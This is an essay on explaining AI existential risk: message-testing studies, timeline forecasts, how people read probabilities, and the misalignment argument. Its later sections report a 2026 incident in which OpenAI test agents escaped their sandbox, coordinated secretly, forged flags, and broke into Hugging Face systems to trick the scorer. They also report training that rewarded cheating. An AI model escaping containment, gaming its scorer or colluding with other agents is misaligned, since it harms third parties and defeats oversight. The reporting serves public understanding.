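Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich. In the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and their result supports this view for individuals. A daughter who talks to her father about extinction needn't fear that he will stop caring about deepfakes. As Freire and colleagues point out, the result leaves open whether extinction warnings redirect research money or regulators' attention.

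*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the largest shift in belief, though with far weaker controls. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard presenting the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded.

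The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most people (54) kept their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The changes depended on how much people had heard before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
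| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing before. Among the experts, the 20% is two people, too few to show a trend.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book the event was about. He is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to report a higher number. The survey also had no comparison group. Still, the pattern by familiarity makes sense, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from them.

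Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. For someone whose purpose is to inform, that result is mixed. The survey didn't test whether newcomers could now explain the argument or name the best objection to it, and they had become surer after only an hour about a question on which specialists disagree.

### How much a single argument does

An older, smaller set of polls gives an idea of how much reading one argument changes people's estimates of AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had written the arguments for its own wiki and called the survey casual. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one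 argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the arguments was a decoy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Some of the movement in such surveys is therefore noise, and a listener who calls an argument compelling may not have absorbed it. But noise would move estimates in both directions, so it can't easily explain the 29 rises and 6 falls at Harvard.

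In the first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, even though they often described the argument as fairly compelling. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments below each argument, and when it removed them in later rounds, estimates rose on average. Nobody answered the objections in that first round, whereas Soares could reply to each one at Harvard, which may be why counterarguments there did not produce the same fall. A campaigner might therefore leave objections out, but someone trying to inform her father should raise them and give the best reply she knows, because he will meet them sooner or later and can't judge the argument without them.

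People also reported substantially lower chances when they clicked on a range than when they typed a number or moved a slider, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. They changed their answers more often with a slider, since it is hard to hit the same point twice. If a husband says "maybe 10%" when his wife presses him for a number, she should not rely on it much.

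The appeal to expert opinion did worse than every other argument, including the decoy. A reader of the post suggested that the experts' figure reassured many participants. The text gave 5% as an example of the chance experts put on extinction, while participants had started at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. Engagious' conservatives rejected the executives' warnings for some other reason, perhaps distrust of the executives. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recommends asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and heads of AI labs don't. Neither result supports this advice, and the question is also hard to ask a relative without starting a quarrel.

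### Why the studies seem to disagree

The headline results look contradictory, but they can all be true because the studies measured different things. Extinction is the weakest message in two studies and raises concern in a third, while an hour on the subject shifts an audience at Harvard. Trippenbach and colleagues compared how well messages prompt political action, Hoes and Gilardi measured how people rate dangers, and Kestin and Soares asked for a probability. A woman can read about extinction, raise her estimate of its probability from 5% to 15%, and still choose a message about her children's safety as the one that would make her write to her senator.

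The audiences differed too. A national online panel includes many people who would never attend an evening lecture on the end of humanity. A spouse falls somewhere in between, because he chose to be with the speaker but didn't choose the topic.

Timing may matter most. Of these studies, only the second Engagious round used the Hugging Face incident, and all of them finished before Coxon's post of 8 September. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have experienced nothing like an AI takeover. They admitted that they had not tested these explanations directly for AI. They said a 1983 television film about nuclear war did move the public because viewers already knew about Hiroshima and bombed cities. By the same reasoning, a real case of AI agents breaking into a company should make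 warnings about loss of control easier to believe. The second Engagious round is consistent with that, so the October 2025 ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues may no longer hold.

The people warning about AI have also changed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The conservatives in July rejected warnings from executives who profit from AI, but they might respond differently to a researcher who resigned, as Coxon did.

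### Present harms first, or extinction first

Campaigners disagree sharply about how to use this evidence. Some would open with present harms because they think concerns about jobs, children and surveillance get people involved. Trippenbach and colleagues add that after a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, people demand rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that these rules would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that this approach could produce age limits for chatbots and go no further. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

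Soares, in the MIRI essay, argues for stating the fear outright. He recalls a dinner where people worried about AI were only willing to tell an elected official that AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that he feared superintelligence would wipe everyone out, possibly starting within three years. Soares also cites SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. Politicians thought it was meant to entrench big companies. Soares finds their suspicion somewhat understandable, because he thinks people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

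Soares's evidence is thin, as he partly admits. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a milder version might have passed, and Soares grants that the episode fits both views. He also relies on praise for his book. Five of the seven national security professionals he approached praised it strongly, but most of the people in AI and most of the elected officials he asked declined to comment. The essay that argues against opening with extinction gives a better example. It credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using that message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A meeting with one legislator gives a campaigner time to explain the steps, which a petition doesn't.

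Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, objects to creating a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that a coalition built on everyone's complaints may drop existential risk. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes how that could happen: the groups that oppose AI companies disagree about what the threat is, and some regard extinction warnings as part of the industry's hype.

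The more personal objection is that opening with present harms is a bait and switch. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses effective altruism's leaders of recruiting people to fight poverty while being devoted to AI risk all along. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a reasonable distinction. He deeply disagrees with people who fear extinction but respects those who sincerely say so. He objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. Trippenbach and colleagues did survey the public to find messages that would move people, although they published both the method and the motive.

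Defenders of the approach reply that the harms are connected. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance and data centres are symptoms, and that the disease is a small group of executives and investors gathering power unchecked. On that view, someone who starts with jobs is already talking about the same problem. The reply works for speakers who believe it, but not for someone who thinks job losses are a passing nuisance and mentions them only because they poll well.

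It also fails when the present harm is exaggerated. Andy Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, has spent much of his time correcting false claims about data centres and the environment. Readers ask why he doesn't let the claims stand for the sake of AI safety. He thinks that, at best, the backlash is a chance to invite more people to think seriously about AI. Environmental harm ranked first in the British index, so campaigners will be most tempted to exaggerate it.

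A speaker can honestly open with a present harm if she cares about it, describes it accurately and mentions her larger fear in the same conversation. The London march did something similar in public, since each of the two groups kept its own cause and marchers could see both. Candour matters even more in a marriage. A stranger who feels tricked by a leaflet throws it away, but a husband who finds out that three weeks of talk about deepfakes were leading up to human extinction will wonder whether later conversations also have a hidden purpose.

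### An opening for each purpose

None of these studies tested a private conversation. Participants read messages on a screen, listened to a script or sat in a lecture hall, and almost none could interrupt. The openings below are therefore based mainly on judgement and partly on these results.

To inform her father, she can ask what he has heard and then tell him what experts think: "Some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. Plenty of other experts think that's very unlikely. I can take you through the argument, and you stop me when a step sounds wrong." Extinction belongs near the start of this conversation because he asked about it. She can leave out the familiar comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* raises the possibility that such comparisons provoke people who rank those dangers higher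 or find the comparison implausible, though its data could not show whether they do.

To explain her worry, she can begin with how it has affected her: "I've been frightened about AI lately, and that's why I've been distant. You don't have to agree with me, but I'd like you to know what it's about." If the subject is her work, she can describe what she does all day before she explains why she thinks it matters. She can leave out statistics until he asks for them.

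When she wants a neighbour to support a rule, she does best to start with a real event and a specific request: "Last summer some AI programs got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. I'd like companies to have to report things like that. I'm also afraid of something much worse, that we could lose control of AI altogether, but you can support the rule without believing that." Mentioning the larger fear is unlikely to lose his support, since people in the Engagious groups backed such measures whether or not they shared it, and he won't find out later that she hid it. If he cares more about the chatbots his children use, he may prefer to start with those, and she can do so if she cares about them too.

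When she discusses the mortgage with her husband, she should start with the choice and the deadline: "The bank needs an answer by the 15th. My views on AI make me nervous about borrowing that much, and I know you see it differently. Could we each say what we'd be most afraid of getting wrong?" He can answer without taking a position on superintelligence, and he may be more worried about the length of his commute than about AI.

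## Explaining when: forecasts, ranges and uncertainty

Once she raises the subject, her husband will probably ask when she expects this to happen. If she answers "around 2030", he will take that as a deadline. The philosopher Toby Ord warns about this in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. Academics who name a year may mean the middle of a range, but most people start holding it against the forecaster as soon as that year passes.

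To answer well, she should name the event, give several dates with a chance attached to each, tell him whose forecast it is and what it rests on, and tell him what would change it. Suppose she says:

> I mean AI that can do nearly all the work people now do at a computer. I put the chance at 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2045. Those are my own numbers, based mostly on how fast AI has been improving at programming. If the AI companies still need their human researchers as much at the end of 2027 as they do today, I'll make the dates later.

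The numbers are invented, but an answer in this form gives him something to question in every sentence.

### Which event the date is for

People who give different dates are often forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists six things that "timelines" can refer to. They include the first AI with a specified ability, the first large effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Any two of these could be years apart.

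The earliest event in most forecasts is the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this milestone the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. That could happen inside one company while offices elsewhere carry on as usual.

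AI that can do most jobs is a different event, and forecasters define it in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Employers might still take years to adopt such a system after it becomes available. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), expects enormous inertia in the real world to delay full social change.

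Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, sets a higher bar for superintelligence: every cognitive task, not just nearly every one. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence to follow quickly, through recursive self-improvement, once AI can do AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests progress could be slower because limits on training data make it easier to improve AI within the human range than beyond it. Someone who expects AI to take over office work in 2030 could therefore expect superintelligence in 2031 or in 2045, and a listener can't tell which from the word "AGI".

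### Where the forecasts stood in early December 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades, even after allowing for their different definitions. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that Sentinel had brought its date forward. Ord's essay gives his own forecast and a later one from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI.

| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
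| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
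| Toby Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Even chance by 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, as Ord reports | Full automation of remote work | Even chance by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 80% before 2100 and, if it comes, an even chance by 2050 |

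OpenAI's date for automating research needs to be explained separately, because companies choose targets partly to motivate staff and investors. According to HotNews.ro, chief executive Sam Altman called March 2028 an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to meet it. A speaker who tells her father that "OpenAI says it will automate research by 2028" is presenting that goal as a prediction.

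The November forecasts rest largely on one investigation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of progress being that fast by November.

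They then extended the trend in several ways. The simple methods put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic published, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

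Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding and still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He thinks some people have overreacted. Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. In OpenAI's data on its staff's work, he finds that the length of tasks AI could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His critique uses little if any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures.

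The expert panel gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, but only on the condition that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the same method gives about 20% by 2039. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and its near-term predictions already looked slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

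That error fits a wider pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events that company leaders predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd had himself argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favours his view, although he also marks his own forecasts as too slow. His scoring covers short-term progress, so a forecaster who underestimated progress in 2026 could still be right that the last stretch to AGI will take decades.

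### Why Ord plans for the whole range

Ord thinks people should give weight to both short and long timelines instead of picking a side. His main reason is that when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect to be the mistaken one about half the time. Someone who is certain of 2028, or certain that nothing will happen before 2045, has to believe that many capable people have missed something obvious.

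Individual forecasters are also less certain than their headline dates suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential terms and got 28% for the term then under way, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the forecast's probability.

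Ord argues that officials can misuse uncertainty in two ways. They may adopt whichever date suits them, as long as some expert considers it possible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Officials may also wait for the experts to agree, which probably won't happen until shortly before the event.

Ord applies the same reasoning to slow projects. A book needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He would also plan for the world to have changed if transformative AI comes late. By 2035, other companies might lead the field, and people who warned of an early catastrophe might have lost their credibility.

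One could argue that listeners should give early dates from people at AI companies more weight than an even split would, because these people are better informed. Company researchers see models that outsiders can't use, and Todd's scoring suggests that company leaders have recently been closer to the truth than outsiders. But insiders also have a financial and reputational stake in the technology, and a good record over 18 months doesn't show that they can forecast ten years ahead. A range is still needed after the November update, because a 35–65% chance before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance of a later date. Even the most alarmed forecasters should therefore have a plan for 2030.

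### How people hear a chance

Some speakers avoid numbers because they sound falsely precise, and say "likely" or "a real possibility" instead. Listeners then supply their own numbers. The best evidence concerns the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In a 2014 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, 25 samples of people from 24 countries read the panel's sentences and consistently placed the chances closer to 50% than the panel intended. They were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

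If a sceptical friend says that AGI this decade is "very unlikely", meaning 3%, her listener may think she means 20% or 30%. Saying "very unlikely, about 3 in 100" is safer, because the number gives the size of the chance and the words help people interpret it.

Percentages confuse people who don't know what the percentage is of. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that a drug carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he said that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, they understood. In 2005 Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that three in ten days like today are followed by rain the next day. In the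 European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day.

Counts also make it easier to combine several pieces of information. In experiments Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, people had to solve problems such as how probable a disease was after a positive test. They reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problem gave percentages and in 46% when it gave counts of people.

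A forecast about AI is harder to express as a count, because we have no record of earlier civilisations that built it. "One in four" here describes how confident the speaker is. Her husband can still test it against her other predictions. If she often gives things a 25% chance, about a quarter of them should happen.

### Showing a trend that doubles

Many early forecasts depend on exponential growth, which people are poor at picturing. They tend to extend it as if it added the same amount each time, an error called exponential growth bias. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a made-up pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but around two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of that.

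It helps to write out the steps for someone who makes this mistake, because telling him "it's exponential" leaves him to do the arithmetic. METR's best-known measure works well for this because it expresses AI's ability as the length of software task it can complete, timed by how long a skilled person takes. At 80% reliability, the May 2026 figure was about three hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that METR's figure had doubled about every 210 days historically and about every 135 days in 2025. He used the 50% reliability version, so applying his rates to the 80% version assumes that the two grow at the same rate.

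She could say, "In May the best AI could do a programming job that takes an expert a morning, and get it right four times out of five. If that length doubles every four and a half months, it will be most of a working day by September, a day and a half by February, three days by next June and six by the end of October 2027." Someone who added three hours at each step instead of doubling would expect only about two working days by then.

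She should also show him the result at the slower rate, because showing only the faster one would hide her most important assumption, the doubling time. With a doubling every 210 days, the figure for the end of October 2027 is about 18 hours, or a little over two working days, which is close to the straight-line guess. Over 18 months, the choice of doubling time affects the estimate almost as much as whether the listener understands exponential growth.

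The measure also has limits that a doubter will eventually find. Naam's objection about tidy tasks applies directly to it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would mean AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. The trend can show that AI is improving quickly, but it can't give a date for AGI by itself.

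### Four equally likely futures

Her invented forecast gave chances of 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2045. Each date includes the chances before it, so "75% by 2045" does not mean that 2045 is a likely year. Subtracting each figure from the next gives four periods with a 25% chance each:

- AI that can do nearly all computer work arrives by the end of 2028.
- It arrives between 2029 and 2032.
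- It arrives between 2033 and 2045.
- It arrives after 2045 or never.

She can write these on four cards and ask her husband to imagine drawing one without looking. This makes the last card as visible as the first, though people who talk about AI for a living rarely mention the outcome on the last card. He can also say exactly where he disagrees, for example if he thinks the first card should be a tenth as likely as the last. They can go back to the cards when they have a choice to make.

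Suppose they are thinking of having a child in July 2027, who would turn 18 in July 2045. Her forecast gives about a three in four chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2045, when the third card's period ends. If that card's 25% is spread evenly over its 13 years, it comes to just under two percentage points a year, so the chance by the child's 18th birthday, six months earlier, is about 74%. The chance that it arrives before the child turns five, in July 2032, is about 47%. None of these figures is the chance that the child's life goes badly, which depends on what the AI does and what people do with it.

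The cards also show how her forecast changes as time passes, even if she learns only that such AI hasn't arrived yet. If 2028 ends without it, she throws away the first card, and the other three each have a one in three chance. The chance of arrival by the end of 2032 falls from 50% to 33%, and by the end of 2045 from 75% to 67%. Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, moves more than six years later, from the end of 2032 to about the middle of 2039.

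### "They keep moving the date"

Her husband may see that shift as an excuse. People who have followed the subject for a few years have seen prominent forecasts change repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's changes are the best documented.

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone. The scenario was meant to show a fast case. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began but was 2028 by publication, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. At the end of December 2025, the group published a new model with later dates. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his new date, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, which reported a delay of about three years.

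Part of that delay came from comparing two different statistics. The forecasters complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers, including The Independent, had compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's median. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median falls well after the most likely year, so the comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay has this shape, with a peak in 2028 and a median in 2030.

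After that the dates moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. In November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Public forecasts have moved much further over a longer period. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, according to a chart in Ord's essay.

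So the forecast date doesn't always move later. The husband could fairly object instead that if a forecast jumps three years because of one partly redacted investigation, it must have had little evidence behind it. She should grant that, and it is a good reason to keep the range wide. But it doesn't favour late dates over early ones, since the November surprise was that progress had been faster than the model allowed.

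They can also agree in advance what a quiet 2027 or 2028 would show. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz tells readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life mostly normal. He thinks forecasters should lose some credibility if nothing happens, in proportion to what they said. Suppose she gives a 25% chance that the AI arrives by the end of 2028, and her husband gives 2%. He has then put 98% on a quiet outcome and she has put 75%, so if nothing happens, the result favours him by a factor of only about 1.3. Against someone who had said 90%, it would favour him by a factor of nearly ten. If the AI does arrive by then, the result favours her over him by a factor of more than twelve.

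She can write her forecast down now, with the event, the chances and today's date, and let him keep the piece of paper.

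## Explaining why advanced AI could end badly, and answering common objections

Her husband could accept every date on that piece of paper and still see no reason to worry, because the dates don't measure danger. To estimate the danger, she has to multiply the chance that advanced AI arrives by the chance of disaster if it does.

She gave a 50% chance that AI able to do nearly all computer work arrives by the end of 2032. If the chance of disaster after that were 10%, the chance of both would be 5%. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 would have such AI by the end of 2032, and 5 of those 50 would end in disaster. The 5% leaves out futures in which the AI arrives later, and the disaster might come years after the AI does.

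A man is 90% sure that advanced AI will arrive by 2032 but thinks the chance of disaster if it does is 1%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.9% risk of disaster. His sister thinks there is only a 20% chance of it arriving by then but a 50% chance of disaster if it does, so her estimate of the risk is 10%. She has far more reason to fear it than he does, even though she thinks it is much less likely to arrive by 2032.

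The woman told her husband that there was a one in five chance of disaster by 2050, and she forecasts about a three in four chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2045. So she must put the chance of disaster at roughly one in four if such AI arrives. She needs to support that figure with an argument about what the AI would do, because evidence about when it will arrive can't support it.

### The argument in five sentences

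1. Some companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work.
2. They train it instead of programming it line by line, so nobody can look up what it will do.
3. Training can leave it working towards something nobody wanted.
4. If it is very capable and working towards the wrong thing, it has a reason to stop us from correcting it.
5. The companies are racing each other, so each is tempted to press on before anyone has solved this.

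Her husband may ask why that would kill anyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's version of the usual answer, which is that an AI might be indifferent to us and wipe us out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could use resources that people need.

All of this concerns loss of control, in which an AI does harm that nobody asked for. In deliberate misuse, a person asks for the harm and the AI complies. A gang could use an obedient AI to shut down a hospital's computers even if the AI had no unintended aims and didn't resist correction. The remedies differ too, because an AI that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is less likely to do harm nobody asked for, but is more useful to the gang.

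A victim may not be able to tell which has happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. Nobody had ordered the attack, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an unknown attacker who might have been using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a model that anyone can download.

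### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test, and it meant each of them to work alone on a sealed-off computer without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products.

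OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out. By 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks had found a way to leave each other notes on an internal service for installing software. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated what the agents did next. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

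They kept going because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject a flag from an agent that had cheated, a conclusion some had drawn from a paper about the test. So they set out to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models were after the test's solutions, but most of them already had their flag. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check for cheating.

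The agents got in by combining login details they found on the public internet with previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models or data it offers the public.

Some agents saw the message board and refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another agent paused, noting that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

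To tell her father about it, she could say:

> Last summer OpenAI was testing how well its AI programs could hack. The programs were supposed to stay inside a sealed-off set of computers, but hundreds of them got out and broke into another company's systems, mostly to find out how to cheat on the test. Nobody told them to do that, and as far as anyone can tell, they weren't trying to take over anything.

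The incident shows that AI agents can work for days towards something their developers didn't want, cooperate without permission and get past real defences. It doesn't show hatred or a wish for freedom. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they went to great lengths to deceive the scorer. The incident is also weak evidence about the products people use every day. By OpenAI's own measurement, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the company later tested them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

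The outside investigation was small. According to its opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and looked mainly at one week of activity. LessWrong readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that the team couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. The team also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, though GPT-5.6 agents had taken part.

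Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape the day before. An unreleased model had got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By the end of July, Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own, the earliest from April.

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf instead blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering, and says that talk of machines with intentions lets the company avoid responsibility. OpenAI's own timeline supports her criticism of its engineering. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. Better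 containment would probably have prevented the break-in, but the agents would still have been trying to cheat.

### How well each step holds up

Hardly anyone disputes that companies are trying to build AI more capable than people. It is less certain whether they will succeed and how far past human ability AI would go. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in October 2023 to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. A slower rise would give people more time to notice mistakes and fix them.

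The claim about training is also well established. A model consists of billions of numbers. During training, software scores the model's output and adjusts the numbers to make higher-scoring output more likely, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring, but they can't read the resulting numbers the way they would read a program.

That doesn't make the system uncontrollable, which is the weakest point in this step of the argument. People manage plenty of things they can't fully inspect, including their employees, by testing them, watching them and limiting what they can reach. Many current models also write out reasoning that people can read. OpenAI wasn't running its software for monitoring that reasoning on those tests, but it says the software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

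The July investigation found direct evidence of unintended aims. During training, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to get at the original, copied it and received a good score. Training therefore reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more common as training went on. The test itself made the problem worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

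A sceptic can fairly reply that cheating on an impossible test is a bad habit, but that to take over the world, an AI would need an aim that lasts from one job to the next. What happened in July is weak evidence of such an aim.

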